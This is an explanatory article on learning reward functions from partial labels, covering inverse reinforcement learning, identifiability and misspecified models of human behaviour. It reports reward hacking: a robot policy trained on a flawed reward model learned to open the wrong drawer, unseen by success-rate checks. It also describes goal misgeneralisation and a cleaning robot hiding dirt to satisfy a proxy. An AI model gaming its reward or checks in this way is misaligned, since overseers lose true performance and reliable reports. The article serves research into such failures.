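# Learning reward functions from partial labels and the risk of optimising the wrong reward

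## What a learned reward is and how it can be wrong

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns its goal from data about what people want. An engineer who cannot write a formula for a careful lift or a considerate driving style can instead supply demonstrations, ratings or pictures of the finished job. One program fits a reward function to that data, and another searches for the behaviour that scores highest on it. The behaviour it finds can still fail at the job. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift an object, but the arm kept receiving reward after it dropped the object, because the camera could no longer see its gripper.

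These labels are nearly always partial. Because people's time is expensive, they label only some of the situations an agent can reach, or give only a coarse rating of a whole attempt. A reward function can agree with every label and still be badly wrong about whatever the labels don't cover.

### States, policies and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* and picks an *action*. For a robot arm, the state might consist of its joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. A *reward function* R assigns each state, or each action in a state, a number for how desirable it is.

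What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of rewards along a course of behaviour with later rewards discounted:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the states and actions in order, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that look for the policy with the highest expected return, usually by trial and error. These methods take the reward as given, but in many real tasks nobody can supply it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that language models are a clear example: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the dynamics append that token to the text, and only the reward is missing.

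*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats Stuart Russell's 1998 formulation of the problem. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Control theorists call the same problem inverse optimal control, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling) uses both names. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the modern version, in which the data is a fixed log of an expert's states, actions and next states, with no rewards.

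A program could copy an expert's actions directly, but Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward is a more transferable description of the task, because the agent can compute a new policy from it if the environment changes. How accurate the reward must be depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a learner whose only job is imitation can use a reward that differs from the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps produce the right behaviour. Such a difference is not acceptable when the learner is supposed to find out what a person wants.

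The *true reward* captures what the people concerned want, and the learner never has full access to it. The *learned reward* is what the learner infers from labels and then optimises. *Regret* is the true return lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

### From a reward to a person's choices

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, a learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the reward produces the person's actions. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally, but then a single mistake by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward. Most methods therefore assume that people usually but not always act optimally.

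The *Boltzmann model* makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. For example, a driver reaches a fork where the left road has a Q-value of 2 and the right road has a Q-value of 1. With β = 1, the driver goes left with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. This probability rises to about 0.993 with β = 5 and falls to 0.5 with β = 0.

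IRL uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. A driver who goes left 73 times in 100 values the left road 1/β more than the other. The choices reveal only this difference, because values of 12 and 11 would produce the same split as values of 2 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices and weight the result by a prior belief about which rewards are plausible. This gives a *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data.

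The *maximum-entropy model*, from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies the exponential to whole courses of behaviour (trajectories) instead of single actions:

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

R(ζ) is the total reward along the trajectory ζ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. If one route home has a total reward of −10 and the only other route has −12, a driver takes the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), about 0.88.

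Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential form above. They describe each route by features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages, and it has the exponential form. The formula is exact for deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, but the original paper uses an approximation for random dynamics.

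The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models behave alike when there are only two routes that split at one fork, but they differ when one choice follows another. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model assigns a third of the traffic to each route. The Boltzmann model splits drivers evenly at the first fork, then splits those on the shared road evenly again, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

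Because of this difference, the two kinds of learner can infer different rewards from the same journeys. Suppose real drivers divide evenly over the three routes. A maximum-entropy learner assigns all three the same reward. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 has to account for two thirds of the drivers choosing the shared road, so it assigns each of the two routes along that road a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the third.

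Later work handles random dynamics by assuming that the person maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, a) + α H(π(s)), where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in state s and α is the weight on this bonus for randomness. The resulting policy is again an exponential rule over actions, but with a "soft" value in place of Q. This value is higher for a road with several good continuations than for a road with one, which restores the even three-way split. Skalse and Abate count this *maximum causal entropy* model, the Boltzmann model and plain optimality as the three standard behavioural models of IRL.

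Economists derived the same rule from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, people act optimally, but each option carries a random bonus or penalty that only the person choosing can see. Kang proves that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) of matching scale, the choice probabilities equal those of the maximum causal entropy model. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a log of behaviour whether a person's inconsistency is noise or the result of hidden reasons.

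Ziebart and colleagues tested how well such models fit real people. They recorded the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips that they had held back. The maximum-entropy model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward, so this test of prediction can't show which model's learned reward was closer to it.

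### Kinds of partial label

Recorded behaviour is only one source of evidence about a reward. Suppose a robot arm should stack a red cube on a blue one. A *demonstration* is a recording of somebody doing this, and it shows which action the person preferred in each state they passed through. It doesn't show why. The person may have swung the arm wide to avoid a glass, or out of habit. The recording also omits states that a competent person never enters, such as a cube wedged under the tray. Finally, a demonstration requires somebody who can perform the task.

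A *success example* requires only a picture of the red cube standing on the blue one. It shows what the end state should look like, but not how the arm should get there or what it may knock over on the way. It also doesn't specify which part of the picture matters, so a lamp that happens to be lit in every photograph predicts success as well as the cubes do. And because a set of success examples contains no failures, the learner needs another source of examples to compare the successes with.

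People can also grade the agent's own attempts. A *label on a whole episode* records whether an attempt succeeded or failed. It takes only one judgement, but if a 200-frame attempt is marked as a success, the label doesn't show at which frame the cube came to rest. *Labels on single timesteps* do show this, but they take 200 judgements and still don't cover episodes that nobody annotated. Xu and Denil's reward models learned from state-by-state labels on 50 recorded trajectories for lifting and 200 for stacking, which are a small sample of what a robot arm can do.

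A *comparison* is a judgement that one short stretch of behaviour is better than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated locomotion using non-experts' comparisons on less than 1% of each agent's interactions with its environment. Comparisons are useful because people can often rank two attempts at something they could neither perform nor score. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show how much better the preferred attempt was or whether it was any good. To estimate the sizes of the differences from many answers, the learner again needs a behavioural model, typically a Boltzmann rule in which people answer less consistently when two attempts are nearly tied and more consistently when the gap is large.

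The last kind of label is a rough reward formula written by an engineer, such as a point for each stacked cube and a small penalty for each second. An ordinary reinforcement learning system takes the formula as the goal. Inverse reward design instead treats it as evidence of the reward the engineer intended, assuming that optimising the formula gives good behaviour in the scenes the engineer had in mind. The formula then leaves open how to value anything absent from those scenes. If no child's hand was ever near the cubes, the missing penalty for hitting one does not mean that the engineer was indifferent to it.

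### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Labels can be clear but scarce. Paul Christiano isolated this problem in an informal 2016 essay and called it *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent acts as usual but sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes or timesteps, while its performance is still measured by the reward from all of them. It can discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this is generally very slow. The aim is to use the unlabelled episodes to help the agent learn almost as fast, and as robustly, as if every episode had a label.

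In the random version, episodes are chosen for labelling by chance. In the active version, the agent requests labels for the episodes where they would help most, and tries to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low. The difference is large when the events that matter are rare. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains a serious mistake and that one episode in 100 gets a label at random. On average, the agent would go through 100,000 episodes, and make the mistake about 100 times, before one of those mistakes was labelled. An agent that could recognise the unusual episode and ask about it would need only one request, but recognising it then becomes the difficult part.

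Much of the task is to find easily measured proxies for the reward and learn when they are reliable. If a cleaning robot's true reward comes from a detailed inspection, the robot may learn that a floor without visible dirt usually passes, and practise against that signal between inspections. Sweeping dirt under a rug makes the floor look clean when it isn't, and because inspections continue, the robot has some chance of finding out that the proxy fails there. In Christiano's problem, true labels keep arriving on whatever the agent is currently doing, whereas a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of labels doesn't change as the agent's behaviour moves away from that data.

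Researchers have since applied the idea to related problems. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* is about robots that keep learning after deployment, where the reward may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as the unknown positions of objects or the user's emotional state. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use semi-supervised learning to build a more informative reward for tasks whose original reward is almost always zero.

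### Four errors that are easy to confuse

*Model misspecification* is a false assumption in the learner about how its data arose or what form the reward takes. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.8 per step takes a prize worth 1 now over a prize worth 5 ten steps later. This is sensible, since the later prize is worth only 0.54 today. A learner that wrongly assumes a factor of 0.99 attributes the choice to the prize's value rather than the person's impatience, and infers that the later prize is worth less than 1.11 instead of 5. Skalse and Abate prove that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

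*Reward misspecification* means that the reward being optimised ranks behaviour differently from the true reward. A false behavioural model can cause this, and so can having too few labels, even if they are accurate. Xu and Denil, for instance, took their labels from the simulator's true reward.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example in Robometer, a reward model that takes eight camera frames of a robot's attempt plus the instruction and outputs a probability of success. When the instruction was to open the middle drawer, Robometer scored attempts that opened the upper drawer about as highly as attempts that opened the right one. The usual accuracy check hid this error because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to mark down. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer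 failure only 54% of the time, close to chance.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised against the wrong reward exploits such a fault. Before training on Robometer, the robot's policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, through clumsiness rather than hacking. Training on Robometer's scores raised that rate by 10.9 percentage points, and this increase was due to hacking. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Correct openings became more common under both rewards, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the hacking.

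A misspecified reward can almost always be hacked, though the optimiser may never find the fault. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem about pairs of reward functions for which no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. In any such pair, either both rewards rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same value. A useful learned reward that ranks policies imperfectly can therefore be hacked in principle, and experiments are needed to find how far a given optimiser does so.

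*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward is correct throughout training. The agent learns a goal that coincides with the right one in the training environment, and it competently pursues the learned goal when the two later differ. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

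The agent that ignores the coin and the robot that opens the wrong drawer both do the wrong thing skilfully, so their failures look similar. A developer can tell them apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. Robometer gives a high score to opening the wrong drawer, so the reward needs repair. The CoinRun reward gives nothing for a missed coin, so a better reward would not have helped. The agent needed training levels in which the coin was somewhere else.

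## Why the same labels fit many rewards

Even with unlimited accurate data and a correct model of the person who produced it, a learner cannot work out what that person wants if several reward functions would have led to exactly the same data. The learner has to choose one of them, and an agent that optimises it may act badly once conditions change.

### Defining ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat a source of labels as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce under it. For demonstrations, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy under the reward R. For comparisons, it is the person's ranking of all courses of behaviour. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*), and every reward R with f(R) = f(R*) fits the data perfectly. The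 set of these rewards is the *ambiguity* of the source. This definition assumes infinite data, so at least as many rewards will fit a real dataset.

Suppose the learned reward is needed only to compute g(R), such as the best policy in a given environment. Ambiguity about the reward is then harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same g. For example, adding 1 to the reward of every step in a task that never ends changes no decision. When the ambiguity is harmful, better processing of the same data can't remove it, because anything an algorithm computes from the data f(R) is the same for every reward that produces that data.

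### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known kind of ambiguity in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Then add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state s′, minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole course of behaviour, these additions largely cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent can't change where it starts, so its best behaviour stays the same. This holds for any environment dynamics, as long as the discount factor is the same.

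A small example shows how different two such rewards can look. An agent starts in state A, can move to B, and from there can reach the goal C, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for going "right" in B and 0 for everything else. The shaped reward uses a potential of 5 at B and 0 at A and C.

| Action | Result | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" in A | moves to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
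| "left" in A | stays in A | 0 | 0 |
| "right" in B | reaches C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| "left" in B | stays in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

Going straight to the goal from A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one. In B, the shaped reward for finishing is −4, but waiting there forever gives −0.5 a step, for a return of −5, so finishing is still better. Anyone who took the shaped rewards as the person's wishes would conclude that the person likes approaching B and dislikes reaching the goal.

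Noisy demonstrations don't separate the two rewards either. In B, the values of "right" and "left" are 1 and 0.9 under the true reward, and −4 and −4.1 under the shaped one. The Boltzmann model depends only on the difference, which is 0.1 in both cases. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes right about 52% of the time under either reward.

### Other changes that leave no trace

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Noisy choices carry information about scale only if the learner knows how noisy the person is, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the probability of each choice the same.

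When an action has several possible outcomes, only its expected reward affects behaviour. If a push succeeds half the time, a learner can add 2 to the reward for success and subtract 2 from the reward for failure without changing any prediction. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. It also allows the reward for an impossible transition to be any number.

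The reward is also ambiguous in states that the demonstrator never visits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if nobody can reach a state, the data contain no information about its reward. Their main theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state. The learner could estimate these only by seeing every action in every state many times. Partial labels provide far less information than that, so they leave more ambiguity than the theorems describe.

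Even more rewards fit the data if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In the three-state example, a perfect demonstrator always goes right. With the other rewards held at their true values, any reward below 0.1 for "left" in B fits the data, so the learner can't determine whether waiting there wastes a little time or is a disaster worth −1,000. A reward of 1 for each action the demonstrator took and 0 for every other action would also fit.

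### What each kind of behaviour reveals

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected under each of the three standard behavioural models. They assume that the model is correct and that the learner knows the demonstrator's full policy.

| Behaviour observed | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal | Finds the best policy in the same environment? | Ranks all policies correctly there? | Guarantees a good policy under new dynamics? |
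|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with every optimal action shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No, except in trivial cases | No |
| Boltzmann | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes | No |

Mistakes are thus informative if the learner knows how the person makes them. Without mistakes, even finding the best policy depends on seeing every optimal action. But a demonstrator who is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one. A learner that allows for this can explain any behaviour with a reward of zero everywhere, because all actions then tie and the person's choice between them was arbitrary. An agent optimising that reward gains nothing by reaching the goal.

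Comparisons also can't detect shaping when two complete courses of behaviour begin in the same state, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and scaling would remain undetermined even if a person ranked every possible gamble over such courses, including physically impossible ones.

Short clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues showed to people, can reveal more. Shaping changes the return of a clip by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the clip ends. A step from A to B and a step spent waiting in A both have a return of 0 under the true reward, but under the shaped reward the first has a return of 4.5 and the second 0. A person who is indifferent between these clips therefore rules out the shaped reward. This works only if people judge what happens in the clip rather than how promising its last frame looks.

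### The identification theorem

For maximum causal entropy behaviour, also known as *entropy-regularised* behaviour, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits. Let V(s) be the demonstrator's best expected return from state s, including the entropy bonus with its weight α. The demonstrator's policy satisfies

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

so Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s). The value Q is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Setting the two expressions equal gives

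R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The data supply the demonstrator's policy π but not its value function V. By the theorem, for every choice of V there is exactly one reward under which π is the demonstrator's best policy and V is its value function. If two choices of V differ by −Φ, their rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ, averaged over next states.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. In the three-state example, with C fixed as a terminal state worth 0, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities. The two remaining unknowns are the potentials at A and B.

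These results also apply beyond small tables of states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same formula for continuous states, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on identifying rewards to general state and action spaces.

The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward α log π(a | s). This reward scores each action only by how often the demonstrator took it in that state, and does not specify a goal. An entropy-regularised agent that optimises it will repeat the demonstrator's action probabilities in any environment, even if the actions have different effects there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a common form of IRL, when restricted to rewards of this type, is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which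 copies actions without inferring a reward. An IRL program can therefore return a valid reward that encodes only which actions to imitate.

### When the environment changes

This ambiguity is harmless if the agent works in the environment where the demonstrations took place, with the same discount factor, because every reward that fits Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy behaviour then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. But the reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions was that the reward should still work in a new environment. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may not predict their new behaviour.

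Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "left" now leads to B and "right" stays put. Under the true reward, the agent still goes to the goal, for a return of 0.9. The shaped reward, stored as a table of states and actions, is still 4.5 for "right" in A. The agent can now get this reward at every step without moving, for a return of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45. Going to the goal would give a return of 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so the agent stays in A forever.

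Potential shaping is safe under any dynamics. The agent failed here because the table records the 4.5, a reward for arriving in B, as a reward for choosing "right". Skalse and Abate note that a reward on transitions and its state-action version are equivalent only under one set of dynamics. If the learner had stored the shaping formula on transitions, the 4.5 would have moved to "left" along with the route to B, and the agent would have reached the goal. But learning a reward on transitions doesn't guarantee this outcome. The data from the original environment contain no case of choosing "right" in A and staying there, so they are consistent with any reward for that transition, including 4.5.

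A small change in dynamics is enough. Suppose instead that "right" in A still leads to B 99% of the time, but the agent slips and stays in A the other 1%. The demonstrations place no limit on the reward for slipping, so a reward of −10,000 is compatible with them. Each attempt to leave A then carries an average penalty of 100, so the agent never tries to leave.

A change in the discount factor can be just as damaging. With the original dynamics and the shaped reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.87 instead of 0.9 goes to B and stays there. The total discounted penalty for waiting forever is now 0.5 / 0.13, or about 3.85, which is less than the penalty of 4 for finishing. If the potential at B were larger, an even smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect.

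Skalse and Abate prove the general result with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically, and a larger distance means a larger worst-case regret. If the new environment's dynamics differ in even one state, rewards that fit any given behaviour can be at distance 1 from each other there. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

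These worst-case results show that some reward fits the data and fails badly, but a particular learner may not choose it. In the three-state example, the true reward is the only one in the shaping family with a single non-zero entry, so a learner that prefers sparse rewards would find it. However, that preference is an extra assumption that the demonstrations can't confirm.

### Choosing a reward by convention

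Many methods add a rule to choose a single reward from those that fit. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule, and say explicitly that it picks one of the fitting rewards without removing the ambiguity. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. A common special case, familiar from economics, is an *anchor action* whose reward is known, such as buying nothing, which has a reward of zero.

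A correct anchor can identify the true reward. In the three-state example, setting the reward for "left" to zero in both A and B forces both potentials to zero and recovers the true reward exactly. Setting the reward for "right" to zero instead fits the demonstrations equally well, but produces rewards of −0.09 for "left" in A and −0.1 for "left" in B. After the swap in A, staying has a reward of 0 and leaving has a reward of −0.09, so the agent never leaves.

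Hao and colleagues also improve how accurately a program can use the chosen reward in a new environment. They estimate the reward and the new policy's values jointly, so that errors in the reward estimate have less effect on the value estimates. This addresses sampling error but doesn't help if the anchor is false.

### Demonstrations from two environments

Better evidence can come from watching people pursue the same reward under different conditions. Suppose one demonstrator acts in each of two environments. The identification formula then gives two expressions for the same reward:

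α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

Each action in each state gives one such equation, and the only unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. No demonstration could reveal that constant, but it doesn't affect any decision.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁ᵃ and T₂ᵃ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

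[ I − γ₁T₁ᵃ   I − γ₂T₂ᵃ ]

for all the actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. There are 2n unknown values, and the missing 1 is the constant.

In the three-state example, two environments can differ obviously and still fail the test. If both actions in C stay put, the required rank is 5. Demonstrations from the original environment and the one with the swap in A give a rank of only 4. They do rule out the shaped reward with a potential of 5 at B, because a person with that reward would mostly stay in A after the swap. But the swap doesn't change how B leads to C, so equal potentials at A and B remain undetectable. If the actions in B are swapped as well, the rank rises to 5. It also reaches 5 if the dynamics stay the same and the second demonstrator has a different discount factor.

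A deadline can have a similar effect. At the last decision, the person weighs only the immediate reward and any known final payment. At the decision before that, they also consider which state the action will lead to, so the change in their behaviour separates immediate from future reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies a reward that doesn't vary with time, again up to a constant. Their result implies that a deadline after three decisions is enough in the three-state example.

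Rolland and colleagues found in simulation that ordinary differences between environments can be enough to pass the rank test. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. Two versions of a 100-state grid also passed, one where the agent's moves were random 20% of the time and one where they were random 40% of the time. From this pair, the researchers' program recovered the reward up to a constant.

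The conditions are hard to meet outside a simulator. The demonstrators must share one reward and follow the assumed behavioural model, and their discount factors, their action probabilities and the environments' dynamics must be known. Two environments that barely differ may pass the test even though small errors in estimating these quantities still produce large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin for estimated dynamics. They also suggest that one person adapting to a changing environment could replace two demonstrators. A learner also benefits if it can choose the environments in which it requests demonstrations.

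A learner cannot identify some rewards no matter how many environments it sees. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, the person's choices cannot reveal how much they like sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single such variable makes the full reward impossible to identify from any number of demonstrators.

The learned reward may still be good enough for a particular new environment, provided that a demonstrator there would add no information about the reward beyond what the existing demonstrators provide. In a 400-state grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues never identified the reward, but demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns.

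Restricting the form of the reward can remove the remaining ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies outside its control. Two demonstrators gave a matrix of rank 552, below the required 799. When the researchers told the learner, correctly, that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, it recovered all three weights exactly. If a real firm's managers also cared about keeping their staff, a learner limited to these three terms would have to represent that motive as a preference for output or capital.

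## Wrong assumptions about the person behind the labels

Ambiguity would remain even if the learner had a perfect model of the person. In practice that model is always partly false, which adds a second source of error. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error, because the learner interprets every new observation with the same false model.

Any reward learner needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals. A chess player who leaves a queen undefended may have missed the threat, may be setting a trap or may be letting a child win, so what the move reveals about the player's goal depends on how skilled and attentive the player is. The three standard models of IRL all treat people as optimal, with or without random noise, but real people deviate from this in systematic ways. Many psychological studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a short delay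 greatly reduces a reward's appeal, while further delay reduces it relatively little. People also avoid or seek risk in ways that expected returns don't explain. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

### Hidden beliefs, plans and options

In an essay on IRL with a false model, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours has to explain the trip by some other goal, such as going for a walk. If the learner doesn't account for forgetting, someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password seems to want to reset passwords. A person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies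 different preferences.

Procrastination causes a similar error. Suppose a tedious task gives Alice a reward of −1 on the day she does it and 5 three days later, and she divides any reward d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5. She therefore puts the task off, and makes the same calculation the next day. On the last possible day the alternative is to get nothing, so she does the work. A learner that assumes a constant discount factor interprets each delay as a rejection of the task, even though she cares about it throughout.

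Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on a simulated case like this, in which Alice had nine days to do a task and did it on the last one. The first learner modelled her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort of the work. When she did the task, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

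A model can contain such errors and still predict behaviour accurately. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a few small mistakes about how the task leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy may therefore select the one with the wrong reward. The mistake shows only when conditions change, for instance when a short cut to the goal appears and the model predicts that the person will ignore it.

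The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. This is *choice-set misspecification*, and Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found it catastrophic in some cases. Suppose a person values fruit at 3, crisps at 1 and buying nothing at 0, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The vending machine has run out of fruit, so in 100 visits the person buys crisps about 73 times and nothing 27 times. A learner that assumes fruit was in stock would expect someone with these values to choose it 84% of the time. Since the person never does, the learner infers that they like fruit less than buying nothing, and an agent that shops for them will avoid fruit even though they like it best.

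The same error can arise when a robot learns from human demonstrations. If a person can't reach over a shelf but the learner assumes they could have made any movement the robot can make, it will infer that they dislike reaching over shelves. Overlooking an option the person does have can do less damage. If the machine also sells nuts and the learner leaves those purchases out of its data, the ratio of crisps to nothing stays the same under the Boltzmann model, and so does the inferred difference in reward between them.

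### Care that varies with the situation

People also don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose a warehouse worker moves drums of solvent, which is hazardous, and addresses parcels, which is routine. Each job offers a better and a worse action, and the true difference in value between the two actions is 2 for the solvent and 3 for the parcels, where a mistake spoils a whole order. The worker is careful with the solvent (β = 2) and careless with the parcels (β = 0.5).

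Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better action equals β times the value gap. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere therefore reads the log-odds directly as the gap:

| | True gap | Worker's β | Log-odds | Better action chosen | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 98% | 4 |
| Parcels | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.5 |

The learner reverses the order of the two gaps. It treats the worker's care as a sign of how much the outcome matters, so it infers that a mistake with the solvent is more than twice as bad as a mistake with a parcel. If the worker had a β of 2 in both jobs, the inferred gaps would be 4 and 6. Both would be double their true size, but their ratio would be right and no decision would change.

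Even with the reversed gaps, the learner still identifies the better action in each job, so an agent that can do both jobs properly will do so. The error matters when the agent has to compromise. If it has time to do only one job properly, it should choose the parcels and lose 2 on the solvent. An agent that optimises the learned reward chooses the solvent instead and loses 3 on the parcels.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

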